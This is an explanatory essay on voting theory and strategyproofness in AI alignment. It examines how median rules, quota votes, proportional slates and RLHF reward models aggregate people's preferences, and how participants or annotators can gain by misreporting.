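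The welfare lost by using the median depends on how each person's loss grows with the distance between their ideal and the result. If each person loses one unit per point of distance, no level has a lower total loss than the median. In the example, the total is 110 at the median and 120 at the honest mean. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the mean is better, with a total of 3,400 against 3,900 for the median. When ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the strategyproof rule with the lowest expected squared loss is the one with evenly spread fixed votes, according to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*.

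The median rule falls further short of the lowest possible total loss when some people care much more than others. Suppose the person at 90 loses ten units per point because careless answers have hurt someone in their family. The total loss is then 560 at 40 but only 200 at 90. The median stays at 40 because it does not depend on how strongly people feel. If the developer asked people how strongly they felt and gave strong feelings more weight, everyone would have a reason to claim strong feelings.

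### Several dimensions at once

A system's behaviour has more than one dimension. A developer might ask people how much weight, from 0 to 1, a chatbot should give to each of privacy, candour and creativity. The developer could then combine the reports using the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median on each dimension separately.

Taking a separate median on each dimension is strategyproof if a person's ideal level on each dimension doesn't depend on the levels chosen on the others, and moving closer to the ideal on any dimension is always an improvement. A false report on privacy then either leaves the privacy result unchanged or moves it further from what the person wants, and it doesn't affect the other two dimensions. For preferences of this kind, a rule that treats participants alike is strategyproof only if it takes a separate median on each dimension, possibly with fixed votes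 included. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) takes this result from earlier work.

Suppose three participants each want a chatbot to give full weight to a different value and none to the other two, so their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On every dimension two people report 0 and one reports 1, so taking the median on each dimension gives (0, 0, 0). The chatbot then gives no weight to any of the values, even though every participant wanted full weight on one of them. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) uses this example to show how the rule can go wrong.

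If people judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal, (0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from each person's ideal. If all three reported (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead, that would be the result, and its distance from each ideal would be √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82. The total distance would fall from 3 to about 2.45. So the rule is not group-strategyproof, and honest reports can lead to a result that every participant likes less than another available one.

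Two of the three could also make a deal without the third. If the first two both report (½, ½, 0), that becomes the result. It is about 0.71 from each of their ideals and about 1.22 from the third person's, who does worse than under honest reporting. But the first person can gain by breaking the deal. If they secretly report (1, 0, 0) while the second person keeps to it, the result is (½, 0, 0), which is only 0.5 from the first person's ideal. When all three have an agreement, nobody gains by breaking it alone, because the other two reports keep the median at one third on every dimension.

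*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) sets out a theorem that, with two dimensions and an odd number of people, the coordinate-wise median is the only strategyproof rule that treats people alike and is efficient, meaning there is never another result that everyone would prefer. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* (2025) notes that the median's total distance in two dimensions is at most √2 times the smallest possible, or about 41% more.

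There is probably no better strategyproof rule to find. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, for any number of dimensions and any group of three or more, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a better worst case for total distance. Treating people unequally can help in a small group, but the advantage disappears as the group grows.

The theorem for two dimensions leaves the choice of axes open. Suppose three people say how often a chatbot should warn and how often it should refuse, and their ideals are (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Taking the median of each answer separately gives one warning and one refusal. The developer could instead ask for the total number of interventions and the difference between warnings and refusals. The totals are 0, 5 and 5, with a median of 5, and the differences are 0, 3 and −3, with a median of 0. These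 medians give 2.5 warnings and 2.5 refusals, so the developer has more than doubled both by changing the questions. Both procedures are strategyproof if people judge results by straight-line distance from their ideals.

### Separate votes on principles

A constitution is a set of principles, each of which is either included or left out. A developer can set a quota for each principle, say half of the participants for one about politeness and two thirds for one about reporting crimes, and adopt every principle that reaches its quota. According to a 1991 theorem by the economists Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou, summarised in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026), quota voting is strategyproof if preferences are separable in the sense of the previous section. Under the same condition, it is also the only strategyproof rule that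 treats participants alike and allows every combination of principles to be adopted.

Quota voting doesn't resist coalitions, because people can trade votes. Suppose three people each propose a principle worth 3 to its proposer and −1 to each of the others. With majority voting and honest votes, all three principles fail by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with 0. If all three people lie and vote for everything, each ends up with 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so they all gain by lying together, as they can with the coordinate-wise median.

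The larger drawback is that nobody can make their answer to one question depend on the outcome of another. Suppose the developer asks three people whether a chatbot may remember personal details and whether users must have a button to erase them. The first person wants both, would accept having neither, and thinks memory without the button is the worst result. The second wants memory and thinks the button is pointless. The third wants neither and also likes memory without the button least.

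| | Allow memory | Require an erase button |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No |
| Third person | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No |

The chatbot gets a memory that users can't erase, which two of the three people consider the worst result. The first person can prevent this by falsely voting against memory. Neither principle then passes, and the first person gets their second choice. They would be lying because the ballot has no way to express "memory, but only with the button". The developer could put the four combinations to a vote instead, but with four possible winners the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The developer could also merge the two principles into one, if somebody notices in time that they are linked.

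A person usually has to guess how others will vote to exploit a condition like this, but Arribillaga and colleagues study cases where no guess is necessary. They call a coalition's misreport obvious if its members can see that it benefits them just by comparing the results possible after an honest report with those possible after the lie. For example, an honest report may leave open a result that every member likes less than anything possible after the lie.

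When preferences can have any shape, the quota determines how large a coalition must be to have an obvious misreport. With 99 participants and simple majority voting on every principle, it needs at least 50 people. Raising the quota to 66 lowers that number to 34, since 34 people can then block a principle. If memory required unanimity, the first person could rule out their worst result by voting against memory, whatever anyone else did. A higher quota therefore makes it easier to profit from a lie about linked principles, even though it looks like a safeguard.

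### Do people's values about AI have the right shape?

The rules described so far depend on single-peaked or separable preferences. There is very little evidence on whether people's values about AI have either property, and most of it is indirect.

*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) suggests that single-peakedness is plausible in an election with one clearly left-wing candidate, one centrist and one clearly right-wing candidate, because it requires only that nobody ranks the centrist last. It is likely to fail when several unrelated issues are at stake. Vincent Conitzer, who wrote the paper, knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked.

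*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), a later study, identified 79 real elections that were single-peaked, and in 78 of them every voter had the same first choice. A developer hardly needs a strategyproof rule when everyone agrees on the winner, so this result is not very encouraging. However, the test for single-peakedness is strict, since one unusual ballot among thousands can make an election fail it, and these voters weren't answering questions about AI.

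In the painkiller vote, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the warning last. Most people may well meet this condition. But someone could reasonably think that a chatbot should either trust adults with the facts or stay out of medicine, and that a shortened answer with a warning is worse than either. Such people can gain by lying under the median rule. Suppose the participant at 90 in the first example feels this way and prefers 30 to 40. This person can lower the median from 40 to 30 by reporting 0.

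However, they would have to know roughly what the others had reported. Arribillaga and colleagues find that, with an odd number of participants and preferences of any shape, no coalition smaller than a majority has an obvious misreport under the ordinary median. But if all the fixed votes are at 0, so that the lowest report wins, even one person can have an obvious misreport. For example, someone who wants refusal most and the warning least can report "full answer" and be certain to avoid the warning.

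OpenAI's survey suggests that a single scale of caution is too simple. People disagreed with its Model Spec on subjects as different as politics and sexual content, and a person can easily want more caution on one and less on the other. Taking a separate median for each subject could accommodate this, provided the subjects don't affect each other.

Meta's forum found that people accept more autonomy for AI agents if the user gives final approval, which is a more serious problem for separate votes. It means that at least some participants' views on autonomy depended on the decision about approval, and separability rules out such dependence.

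A developer could measure both properties quite cheaply before choosing a rule. It could ask people to rank at least three levels of caution and count how many put a middle level last. It could also ask how they would vote on one principle if another had already passed, and how they would vote if the other had failed.

### Drawing a participant at random

Random dictatorship, which draws one participant by lot and adopts their favourite, is strategyproof for preferences of any shape. A participant's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they do best by having named their real favourite. Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance shows that there are few alternatives.

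Drawing one reported favourite at random can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and there is also a shared option worth 0.9 to all ten. Nobody reports the shared option, because it is nobody's favourite. Whichever favourite is drawn, one person gets 1 and nine get 0, so average welfare is 0.1 instead of the 0.9 the shared option would have given. With a hundred people and a hundred favourites, it would be 0.01. The Schulze method, which is not strategyproof, would have chosen the shared option from the ten people's honest rankings, because nine of them prefer it to any given favourite.

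Random dictatorship doesn't resist coalitions either, although here a coalition would be welcome. If two of the ten agree to report the shared option, each has a two-in-ten chance of getting 0.9 and can expect 0.18 rather than 0.1. If all ten agree, everyone gets 0.9 for certain. But each person could still gain 0.01 by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, because a one-in-ten chance of 1 is worth 0.1 and the same chance of 0.9 is worth 0.09. If all ten do so, each loses 0.8.

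### Slates that represent groups

A developer may want a fixed number of principles, or a short list of statements that reflects the range of opinion, and quota voting can't guarantee either. The simplest way to fill a list of, say, three statements is approval voting, in which everyone marks the statements they accept and the three with the most marks get in. This is strategyproof if people care only about how many of the statements they accept are on the list, because marking a statement they don't accept can only help it get in, and leaving one they accept unmarked can only hurt its chances.

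Approval voting can shut out large minorities. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with three places to fill, where five voters approve A, B and C, and four approve only D. A, B and C win the three places, so four of the nine voters get no candidate they approve.

Proportional approval voting corrects this by giving each voter diminishing returns. A list earns 1 point from a voter for the first statement on it that they accept, another ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins. In the example, replacing C with D lowers the list's score by ⅓ for each of the five voters and raises it by 1 for each of the four, so D gets on the list.

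But under diminishing returns, people can gain by appearing worse off than they are. In another of Peters's examples, three voters accept A, B and C, two accept A, B and D, and there are again three places. With honest ballots, ABC scores 8.5 points and ABD about 8.17, so ABC wins. If one of the last two voters claims to accept only D, ABC falls to 7 points and ABD to about 7.33, so ABD wins and this voter gets all three of the statements they really accept. Theorists call this free riding, because the voter relies on others to support A and B and uses their own ballot to demand D.

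Peters proves that the problem isn't specific to this method. The theorem, which he first published in 2018, covers lists with at least three places, more candidates than places, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of places. No rule can then meet three modest conditions:

- If there are k places, and at least 1/k of the voters accept one statement and nothing else, while no one outside the group accepts it, that statement gets in. (Peters requires this only when any two ballots are either identical or have no statement in common.)
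- No voter can get an additional statement they accept onto the list, while keeping those they already had, by leaving statements off their ballot.
- The list contains no statement that nobody accepts, as long as there are enough others to fill it.

The proof for three voters, four statements and three places changes one ballot at a time. Suppose the first voter accepts A and B, the second only C and the third only D. The first condition guarantees places for C and D, and either A or B takes the last one. The names are interchangeable, so suppose it is A. Now let the second voter accept A as well as C. The list must still be ACD, because otherwise this voter could get both A and C by leaving A off, which restores the earlier ballots. Next, let the first voter accept only B. The first condition now guarantees places for B and D, and the last place must go to C. If it went to A, the first voter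 could have secured both A and B at the previous step by leaving A off the ballot. Six more steps of the same reasoning lead back to the original ballots and a contradiction.

Peters found this proof with a SAT solver, the kind of program Lederer used for rankings. Other researchers later found a gap in the step that extends the proof to more candidates, and Peters closed it in 2020 by adding the third condition.

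The theorem does not cover every case. When a list has only two places and the number of voters is odd, approval voting is both proportional and strategyproof. The solver also found rules that work for some small groups whose size is not a multiple of the number of places. Those rules are little help in practice, because a slightly stronger version of the first condition makes the impossibility hold for every group of at least k² voters, where k is the number of places (25 voters for a list of five). When the statements lie on a line and each voter accepts an unbroken stretch of it, the solver found no conflict in small cases, but nobody had found an attractive rule.

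Letting a popular statement fill several places, as a party fills several seats in parliament, doesn't avoid the problem. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) shows that no rule that treats voters alike can be strategyproof and also guarantee a place to every statement that is the only one accepted by at least 1/k of the voters, where k is the number of places. The result again requires at least three places and more statements than places, and the number of voters must be a multiple of 2k. It assumes that voters may use any false ballot and judge a list by how many of its places go to statements they accept.

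They also point out that the conflict disappears if the result is a set of probabilities rather than a list. A developer could draw a statement from these probabilities for each conversation, so that every group's principles applied to a fair share of conversations. But users would then get different answers to the same question for no reason they could see.

### Slates written by a language model

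In generative social choice, a language model, rather than the participants, writes the statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses the model to predict how well a given statement would represent a given participant and to write new statements that suit a given group. To make a list of five statements for 100 people, the procedure looks for a statement that represents a group of 20 as well as possible, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with everyone else.

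If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that when the procedure assigns each statement to an equal share of the participants, no group large enough to deserve a statement can find one that would bring all its members to a level of satisfaction that none of them reaches with their assigned statement.

In a trial, Fish and colleagues turned the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy into five statements and showed them to 100 new people, 84 of whom said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe another pilot of the approach, which produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

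The conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness seems to apply here too. If participants simply accept or reject statements and want as many acceptable ones on the list as possible, the two impossibility theorems suggest that some of them will sometimes gain by misreporting. Balanced justified representation is more demanding than the fairness conditions in both theorems, and five statements for 100 people meet the theorems' numerical requirements. Fish and colleagues also allow a list to contain the same statement twice, which is the case that Delemazure and colleagues cover.

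For example, suppose a procedure chooses three statements to represent six people, so each statement needs two supporters. The first person accepts A and B, the second and third accept A, the fourth accepts B, and the last two accept C. A has the most support, so the procedure adds it and sets aside two of its supporters, say the first and second. It then adds C and sets aside the last two people. The third and fourth people don't accept any statement in common, so B isn't guaranteed the last place. If the first person had hidden their support for A, the second and third would still have secured A, and the first and fourth would have secured B. In an exercise based on written opinions, the first person could do this by leaving out the views they expect others to express.

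The answer changes if each person needs only one statement on the list to speak for them. This is closer to how Fish and colleagues think of a slate, since each of their statements is meant to express a whole viewpoint. For this case, Delemazure and colleagues recommend Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which picks the list that gives the largest number of voters at least one statement they accept. Voters who already have such a statement have no reason to lie, and those left with none can't gain by lying, because an honest ballot already gives full support to every list that would satisfy them.

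Strategyproof rules give up proportionality. Boehmer and colleagues describe ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. A list that gives both opinions equal space leaves nobody out, but it badly misleads anyone who reads it to learn what the group thinks. Their version of balanced justified representation would give the majority nine tenths of the space. Participants who know that a developer will read the list to learn what the group thinks have a reason to care how much space each opinion gets, so they again have an incentive to misreport.

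Boehmer and colleagues also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the language model's predictions of people's satisfaction become less accurate. A misleading opinion has a similar effect to a bad prediction, except that the participant chooses the size and direction of the error. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion, their system produced more satisfying and more proportional slates than four alternatives. However, the drug reviewers were not competing for a place on a slate, so that test does not show how the system would perform with participants who were.

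## Training a model on strategic feedback

People can read and dispute a slate or a constitution, but RLHF produces no such text. It uses annotators' choices to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. The annotators still take part in a kind of election, because fitting one set of scores to the choices of people who disagree amounts to applying a voting rule.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

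Take a single prompt and a pool of candidate responses. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores if four conditions hold:

- The developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every possible pair.
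- Both responses in a comparison come independently from the same pool.
- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- Some set of finite scores fits the data best.

The proof takes only a few lines. Fitting the model means choosing the scores r that make the observed choices most probable. If the developer raises r(y) a little, the fit improves or worsens in proportion to the gap between how often y really wins and how often the model predicts that it wins. At the best fit this gap is zero for every response y:

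average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average share of annotators who prefer y to z = Borda(y)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

In the painkiller vote, where the warning narrowly beat the full answer, the Borda scores are 0.68 for the full answer, 0.70 for the warning and 0.12 for refusal. The fitted rewards, in the same order, are about 1.96, 2.03 and 0. If five supporters of the full answer falsely choose refusal over the warning whenever they compare the two, the rewards become about 1.78, 1.77 and 0, and the full answer now has the highest reward. The warning still beats the full answer by 52 to 48 in a direct comparison, because nobody has changed their choice between those two.

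The next training step amplifies these tiny gaps. In the standard formula, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the developer favours high rewards. Suppose the full answer and the warning were equally likely before training and β is 50. With honest annotators, the trained model gives the warning about 27 times as often as the full answer. With the five liars, it gives the full answer about twice as often as the warning.

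Real reward models meet the four conditions only roughly. They are trained on a small sample of comparisons and must generalise to other prompts and responses, so their rankings can differ from the Borda scores.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair of responses, then train only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. The warning wins two contests, the full answer one and refusal none. Five liars cannot change any of these results. Making refusal beat the warning would take 39 liars, and all three responses would then tie with one win each.

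*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly lists rules that respect head-to-head majorities among the possible defences against strategic annotators. However, these rules treat a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. They aren't strategyproof either, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the Copeland rule as it does to any other.

### How one annotator can gain

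A developer who records which annotator made each choice can fit a separate reward function for each annotator and decide openly how to combine them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when annotators try to exploit this approach.

Each response is represented by a list of known features, such as how frank or cautious it is. An annotator's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are private. An honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, so they usually but not always pick the response they like better. An annotator misreports by choosing as if they had different weights.

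Because annotators' choices are partly random, Kleine Buening and colleagues define a gain using expected utility. An annotator gains if choosing according to some false set of weights gives them a higher expected utility, judged by their true weights, than choosing honestly would. This utility comes from the trained model's behaviour, and the reward model's scores matter only through their effect on that behaviour.

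The simplest example has two annotators and two responses. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). The developer wants the response with the higher total utility.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| First annotator's real utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
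| Second annotator's real utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Real total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First annotator's utility if their weights were (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total that the developer then sees | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Honest reports lead the developer to choose a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike something they don't care about, by reporting the weights (1, −1), the developer chooses b. The first annotator's utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second's falls from 1/2 to 0, and their real total utility falls from 1 to 3/4.

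Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first annotator picks b over a in about 56% of comparisons if honest and about 68% if dishonest. The misreporting would be hard to notice because someone who really disliked the second feature would produce the same data.

Prioritising the worst-off annotator doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the utility of whoever gets least. Suppose the second annotator's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Response a then gives both annotators 1/2, while b gives the second only 3/8, so the method picks a. If the first annotator again claims the weights (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from a, so the method picks b. This raises the first annotator's actual utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

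The damage can be much greater. Suppose there are eleven annotators and three features. Ten annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.1, the eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the third. Response a has almost one unit of the first feature. Response b has 0.01 units of the second and very slightly more of the third than a has of the first. Response a is worth about 1 in total and b is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh annotator claims to give the third feature a weight of 1, b appears to be worth slightly more than a. The developer then picks b, which gains the eleventh annotator 0.01 and reduces total utility by 99%. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the loss arbitrarily close to total, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues that maximises total utility while allowing for estimation error.

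The example relies on the other ten having weak preferences. Each uses a tenth of the strength that the method allows, while the liar uses all of it. A developer could prevent this outcome by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall length, but that would discard information about how strongly people feel. Rescaling also wouldn't fix the two-annotator case. The false weights would shrink to about (0.71, −0.71), and b would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

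### What a strategyproof method gives up

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. With ten annotators that is a tenth, and more data doesn't help. They stress in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that this is a worst-case result, and a strategyproof method may do far better on ordinary preferences.

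The proof encodes any election as a training problem. Each option becomes a response with a feature that no other response has. Each annotator has a weight of 1 for their favourite, a weight just below 1 for their second choice, and weights close to zero for the rest, in the order of their ranking. A strategyproof training method applied to these annotators is then a strategyproof voting rule. If the rule is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one annotator is a dictator or at most two options can win.

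A dictator's rule does badly when all the other annotators disagree with the dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other k − 1 annotators rank B first and A last. The rule picks A, which has a total value of about 1, even though B has a total value of about k. A rule with only two possible winners does even worse when every annotator's top two choices are among the other options, because the winner then has almost no value to anyone.

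According to the proof, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over dictatorships and rules with two possible winners. Gibbard's 1977 theorem, as stated in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), is weaker because it also allows rules that depend on one person's ranking but don't pick that person's favourite. The lottery is guaranteed to consist entirely of dictatorships only if the rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another, and a training method doesn't have to meet that requirement.

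The difference matters because the proof, as written, misses strategyproof rules that sometimes pick a person's lower choices. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives examples of these rules. One such rule draws an annotator at random and tosses a coin between their top two responses. Nobody can gain by lying, since it is best to list one's real top two first. Kleine Buening and colleagues test random rules on a case in which everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, which is nearly as good. In that case, the coin-toss rule picks the shared second choice half the time and so gets more than half of the best possible welfare, far above 1/k.

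The 1/k bound is still correct, and has a shorter proof. Suppose there are k annotators and k responses, and each annotator values only one response, a different one for each. At first, all their preferences are extremely weak. The responses' chances of being chosen add up to 1, so at least one annotator's favourite has a chance of 1/k or less. Now suppose that favourite becomes worth 1 to that annotator, while the others' preferences stay the same. If honestly reporting the stronger preference raised the favourite's chance, the annotator could have gained earlier by exaggerating. A strategyproof method doesn't allow that, so the chance stays at 1/k or less. The method's total welfare is then at most about 1/k, whereas choosing this annotator's favourite would have given 1.

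The argument also shows that the loss occurs because a strategyproof method can't respond to one annotator's claim to care more than the others, even when the claim is true.

### Models that answer by lottery

Picking an annotator at random and adopting their favourite response reaches the 1/k bound as long as no response gives anyone negative utility, since each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting what they like best. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that if responses can do harm, this lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The bad cases arise when a few people feel strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

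They also find that ordinary RLHF can behave like this lottery. For this result, they assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, that users' requests resemble the training comparisons, that each request offers two possible responses, and that the trained model picks between them with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Everyone's average welfare is then the same as if the model answered each request by drawing an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. This follows from the balance condition behind the Borda result, under which predicted and actual win rates agree at the best fit. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, the method is strategyproof.

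This seems to contradict the finding that five liars can change the top response in the painkiller vote. The two results differ in how the developer uses the scores. Suppose the model chooses between a random pair of the three policies each time a user asks. These are the overall chances of each answer:

| | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 45.3% | 46.7% | 8.0% |
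| Five supporters of the full answer bury the warning | 45.3% | 45.0% | 9.7% |

The five liars have shifted 1.7 percentage points from their second choice to their last, and the full answer is no more likely than before. Burying helps only when the developer trains the model to favour the highest-scoring response, because the lie can then change which response that is. Annotators therefore have much less reason to lie when the model reproduces their disagreement than when it turns a narrow lead into near certainty.

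When annotators' choices are noisy, some of the incentive to misreport returns. An honest annotator with a mild preference might pick the response they prefer only 56% of the time. Picking it every time would make the model more likely to give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove full strategyproofness only in the limit where annotators' choices have no randomness.

They also show that a developer can decide each kind of request by a separate vote, such as a majority vote, and the method remains strategyproof. Like the separate votes on constitutional principles, this requires separable preferences, which the assumption of weighted sums guarantees.

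Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare a lottery loses on real preferences, using human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The last set came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers reduced each response to 15 features. In all four sets, the lottery lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which way each consideration should count but disagreed on how much it mattered, so almost anybody's favourite was acceptable to the rest. The lottery left some annotators of language-model responses worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did the welfare-maximising rule. The researchers calculated these effects from the choices and did not train a language model, and the data don't show how people would have answered if they had wanted to manipulate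 the result.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids lotteries by restricting what the model can do. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes an annotator's observed choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from their own comparisons.
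2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind that annotator's choices. The region shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
3. Pick one point from each annotator's region, and take the median of these points on each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible choice of points, which gives a whole set of medians.
4. Score each policy the model could adopt by its value under the least favourable median in the set.
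5. Train the model to follow the policy with the best score.

The incentive guarantee assumes that the possible policies, plotted by the average amount of each feature they produce, fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The developer can then turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The two-annotator case doesn't meet this condition, since choosing b gives more of the first feature only by giving up the second.

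With such a box and perfectly known weights, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, and an annotator can't change it in their favour by lying, just as nobody could with the median level of caution. So the method is exactly strategyproof in this ideal case.

With limited data, an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero by accident, and an annotator may benefit from exaggerating to make sure it doesn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the possible gain by a constant times

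κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per annotator, k the number of annotators and δ the small probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons tell the developer little about some of the features a policy could produce. It has to cover every policy, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them. Annotators can't influence κ, as it depends on the pairs they see and not on their choices.

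Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. With 15 features (d) and 60 comparisons per annotator (n), √(d/n) is still 0.5 before the other factors are included, so the bound guarantees little for someone who spends half an hour on a survey. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method's guarantee on group welfare still holds when annotators exaggerate but keep the right signs.

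That guarantee limits the average welfare loss relative to the best policy to the sum of two terms. One shrinks like √(d/k) as annotators are added. The other grows like k√(d/n), so a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep that term constant. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase.

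This conclusion needs a further condition, because the proof relies on the median of many annotators' weights being close to the mean. The two are close when the weights are spread symmetrically, but may not be when they are lopsided. Suppose there are three features, each adjustable from −1 to 1. A third of the annotators have weights (3, −1, −1), a third (−1, 3, −1) and a third (−1, −1, 3). The median is −1 on every feature, so the method turns all three features down, and each annotator gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. Turning all three up would have given each annotator 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. With a million annotators split this way, the median would still be −1, and the method would still choose the worst policy for total welfare.

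Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only one liar at a time, so their proofs don't cover coalitions. The same example shows that coalitions can succeed. Suppose there is one annotator of each type, and the first two agree to claim that they like both of the first two features. The method then turns these features up and the third down. The two liars each get 3 instead of −1, and the third annotator falls from −1 to −5. This is vote trading, as with separate votes on principles, and it requires only two people who know each other's preferences.

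The preprint contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well a list of known features would describe what people like about a language model's responses, or whether a real model could adjust those features independently. For example, a chatbot that explains drug doses more fully will usually also be riskier.

### Paying annotators for honesty

A method that can charge people can avoid the 1/k bound, because payments give it another way to discourage lying. The classic approach, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else.

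In the two-annotator case, if the first annotator lies to get b, they must pay the 1/2 that the second loses when b replaces a, which leaves them with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Honest reporting would leave them with 1/2 and nothing to pay, so the developer gets honest reports and the best response. However, the second annotator pays 1/4 even when everyone is honest, because without their report the first would have had b.

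Several groups have adapted payments to language models. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Haoran Sun and colleagues, 2024) designs payments for cases where a developer fine-tunes one model on several parties' reward models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, 2024) has annotators state their opinions as probabilities and combines these directly. Its mechanism makes honest reports optimal, and the resulting rule maximises a measure of social welfare. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) reports that Soumalias and colleagues use auction-style payments in online advertising.

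This approach suits advertising because an advertiser knows roughly what a favourable mention is worth and expects to pay for it. It suits moral views about a chatbot less well. VCG needs everyone to weigh the outcome against money on the same scale, though it doesn't need a ground truth. A rich annotator can afford to report a larger value than a poor one who cares just as much. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never help with abortions, or should always do so, may refuse to name a price. Charging people because their honest moral objection changed the result would probably look like fining them for disagreeing.

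VCG is also vulnerable to coalitions. If two annotators both claim an enormous preference for b, b would still win if either one's report were removed, so neither pays anything.

Other schemes reward people for their answers instead of charging them for their influence. A developer can pay for accuracy if the truth comes out later. Otherwise, peer prediction can reward an annotator according to how their report relates to other people's reports. A simple version that pays for agreement would encourage people with unusual values to imitate the majority. More careful versions correct for this, but a group can still agree on what to say. A more basic problem is that these payments remove the temptation to answer carelessly but may not deter an annotator who wants to change how millions of people's chatbots behave, since lying would lose them only a few dollars.

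### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

Hao and Duan use influence over the result, rather than payments, as the incentive. They consider a navigation app that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right, for example that a road is congested or that it isn't. Each driver has a private belief, expressed as a probability, and may exaggerate it to have more effect on the result. Hao and Duan compare this with the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

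In each round, the platform averages the drivers' reports, with equal weights at first, and fine-tunes its language model on the averages. When it later learns what the traffic was really like, it raises the weight of drivers who were accurate and lowers the weight of those who were not. Detectors in the road surface can supply the traffic data, and California's transport department collects data from nearly 40,000 of them.

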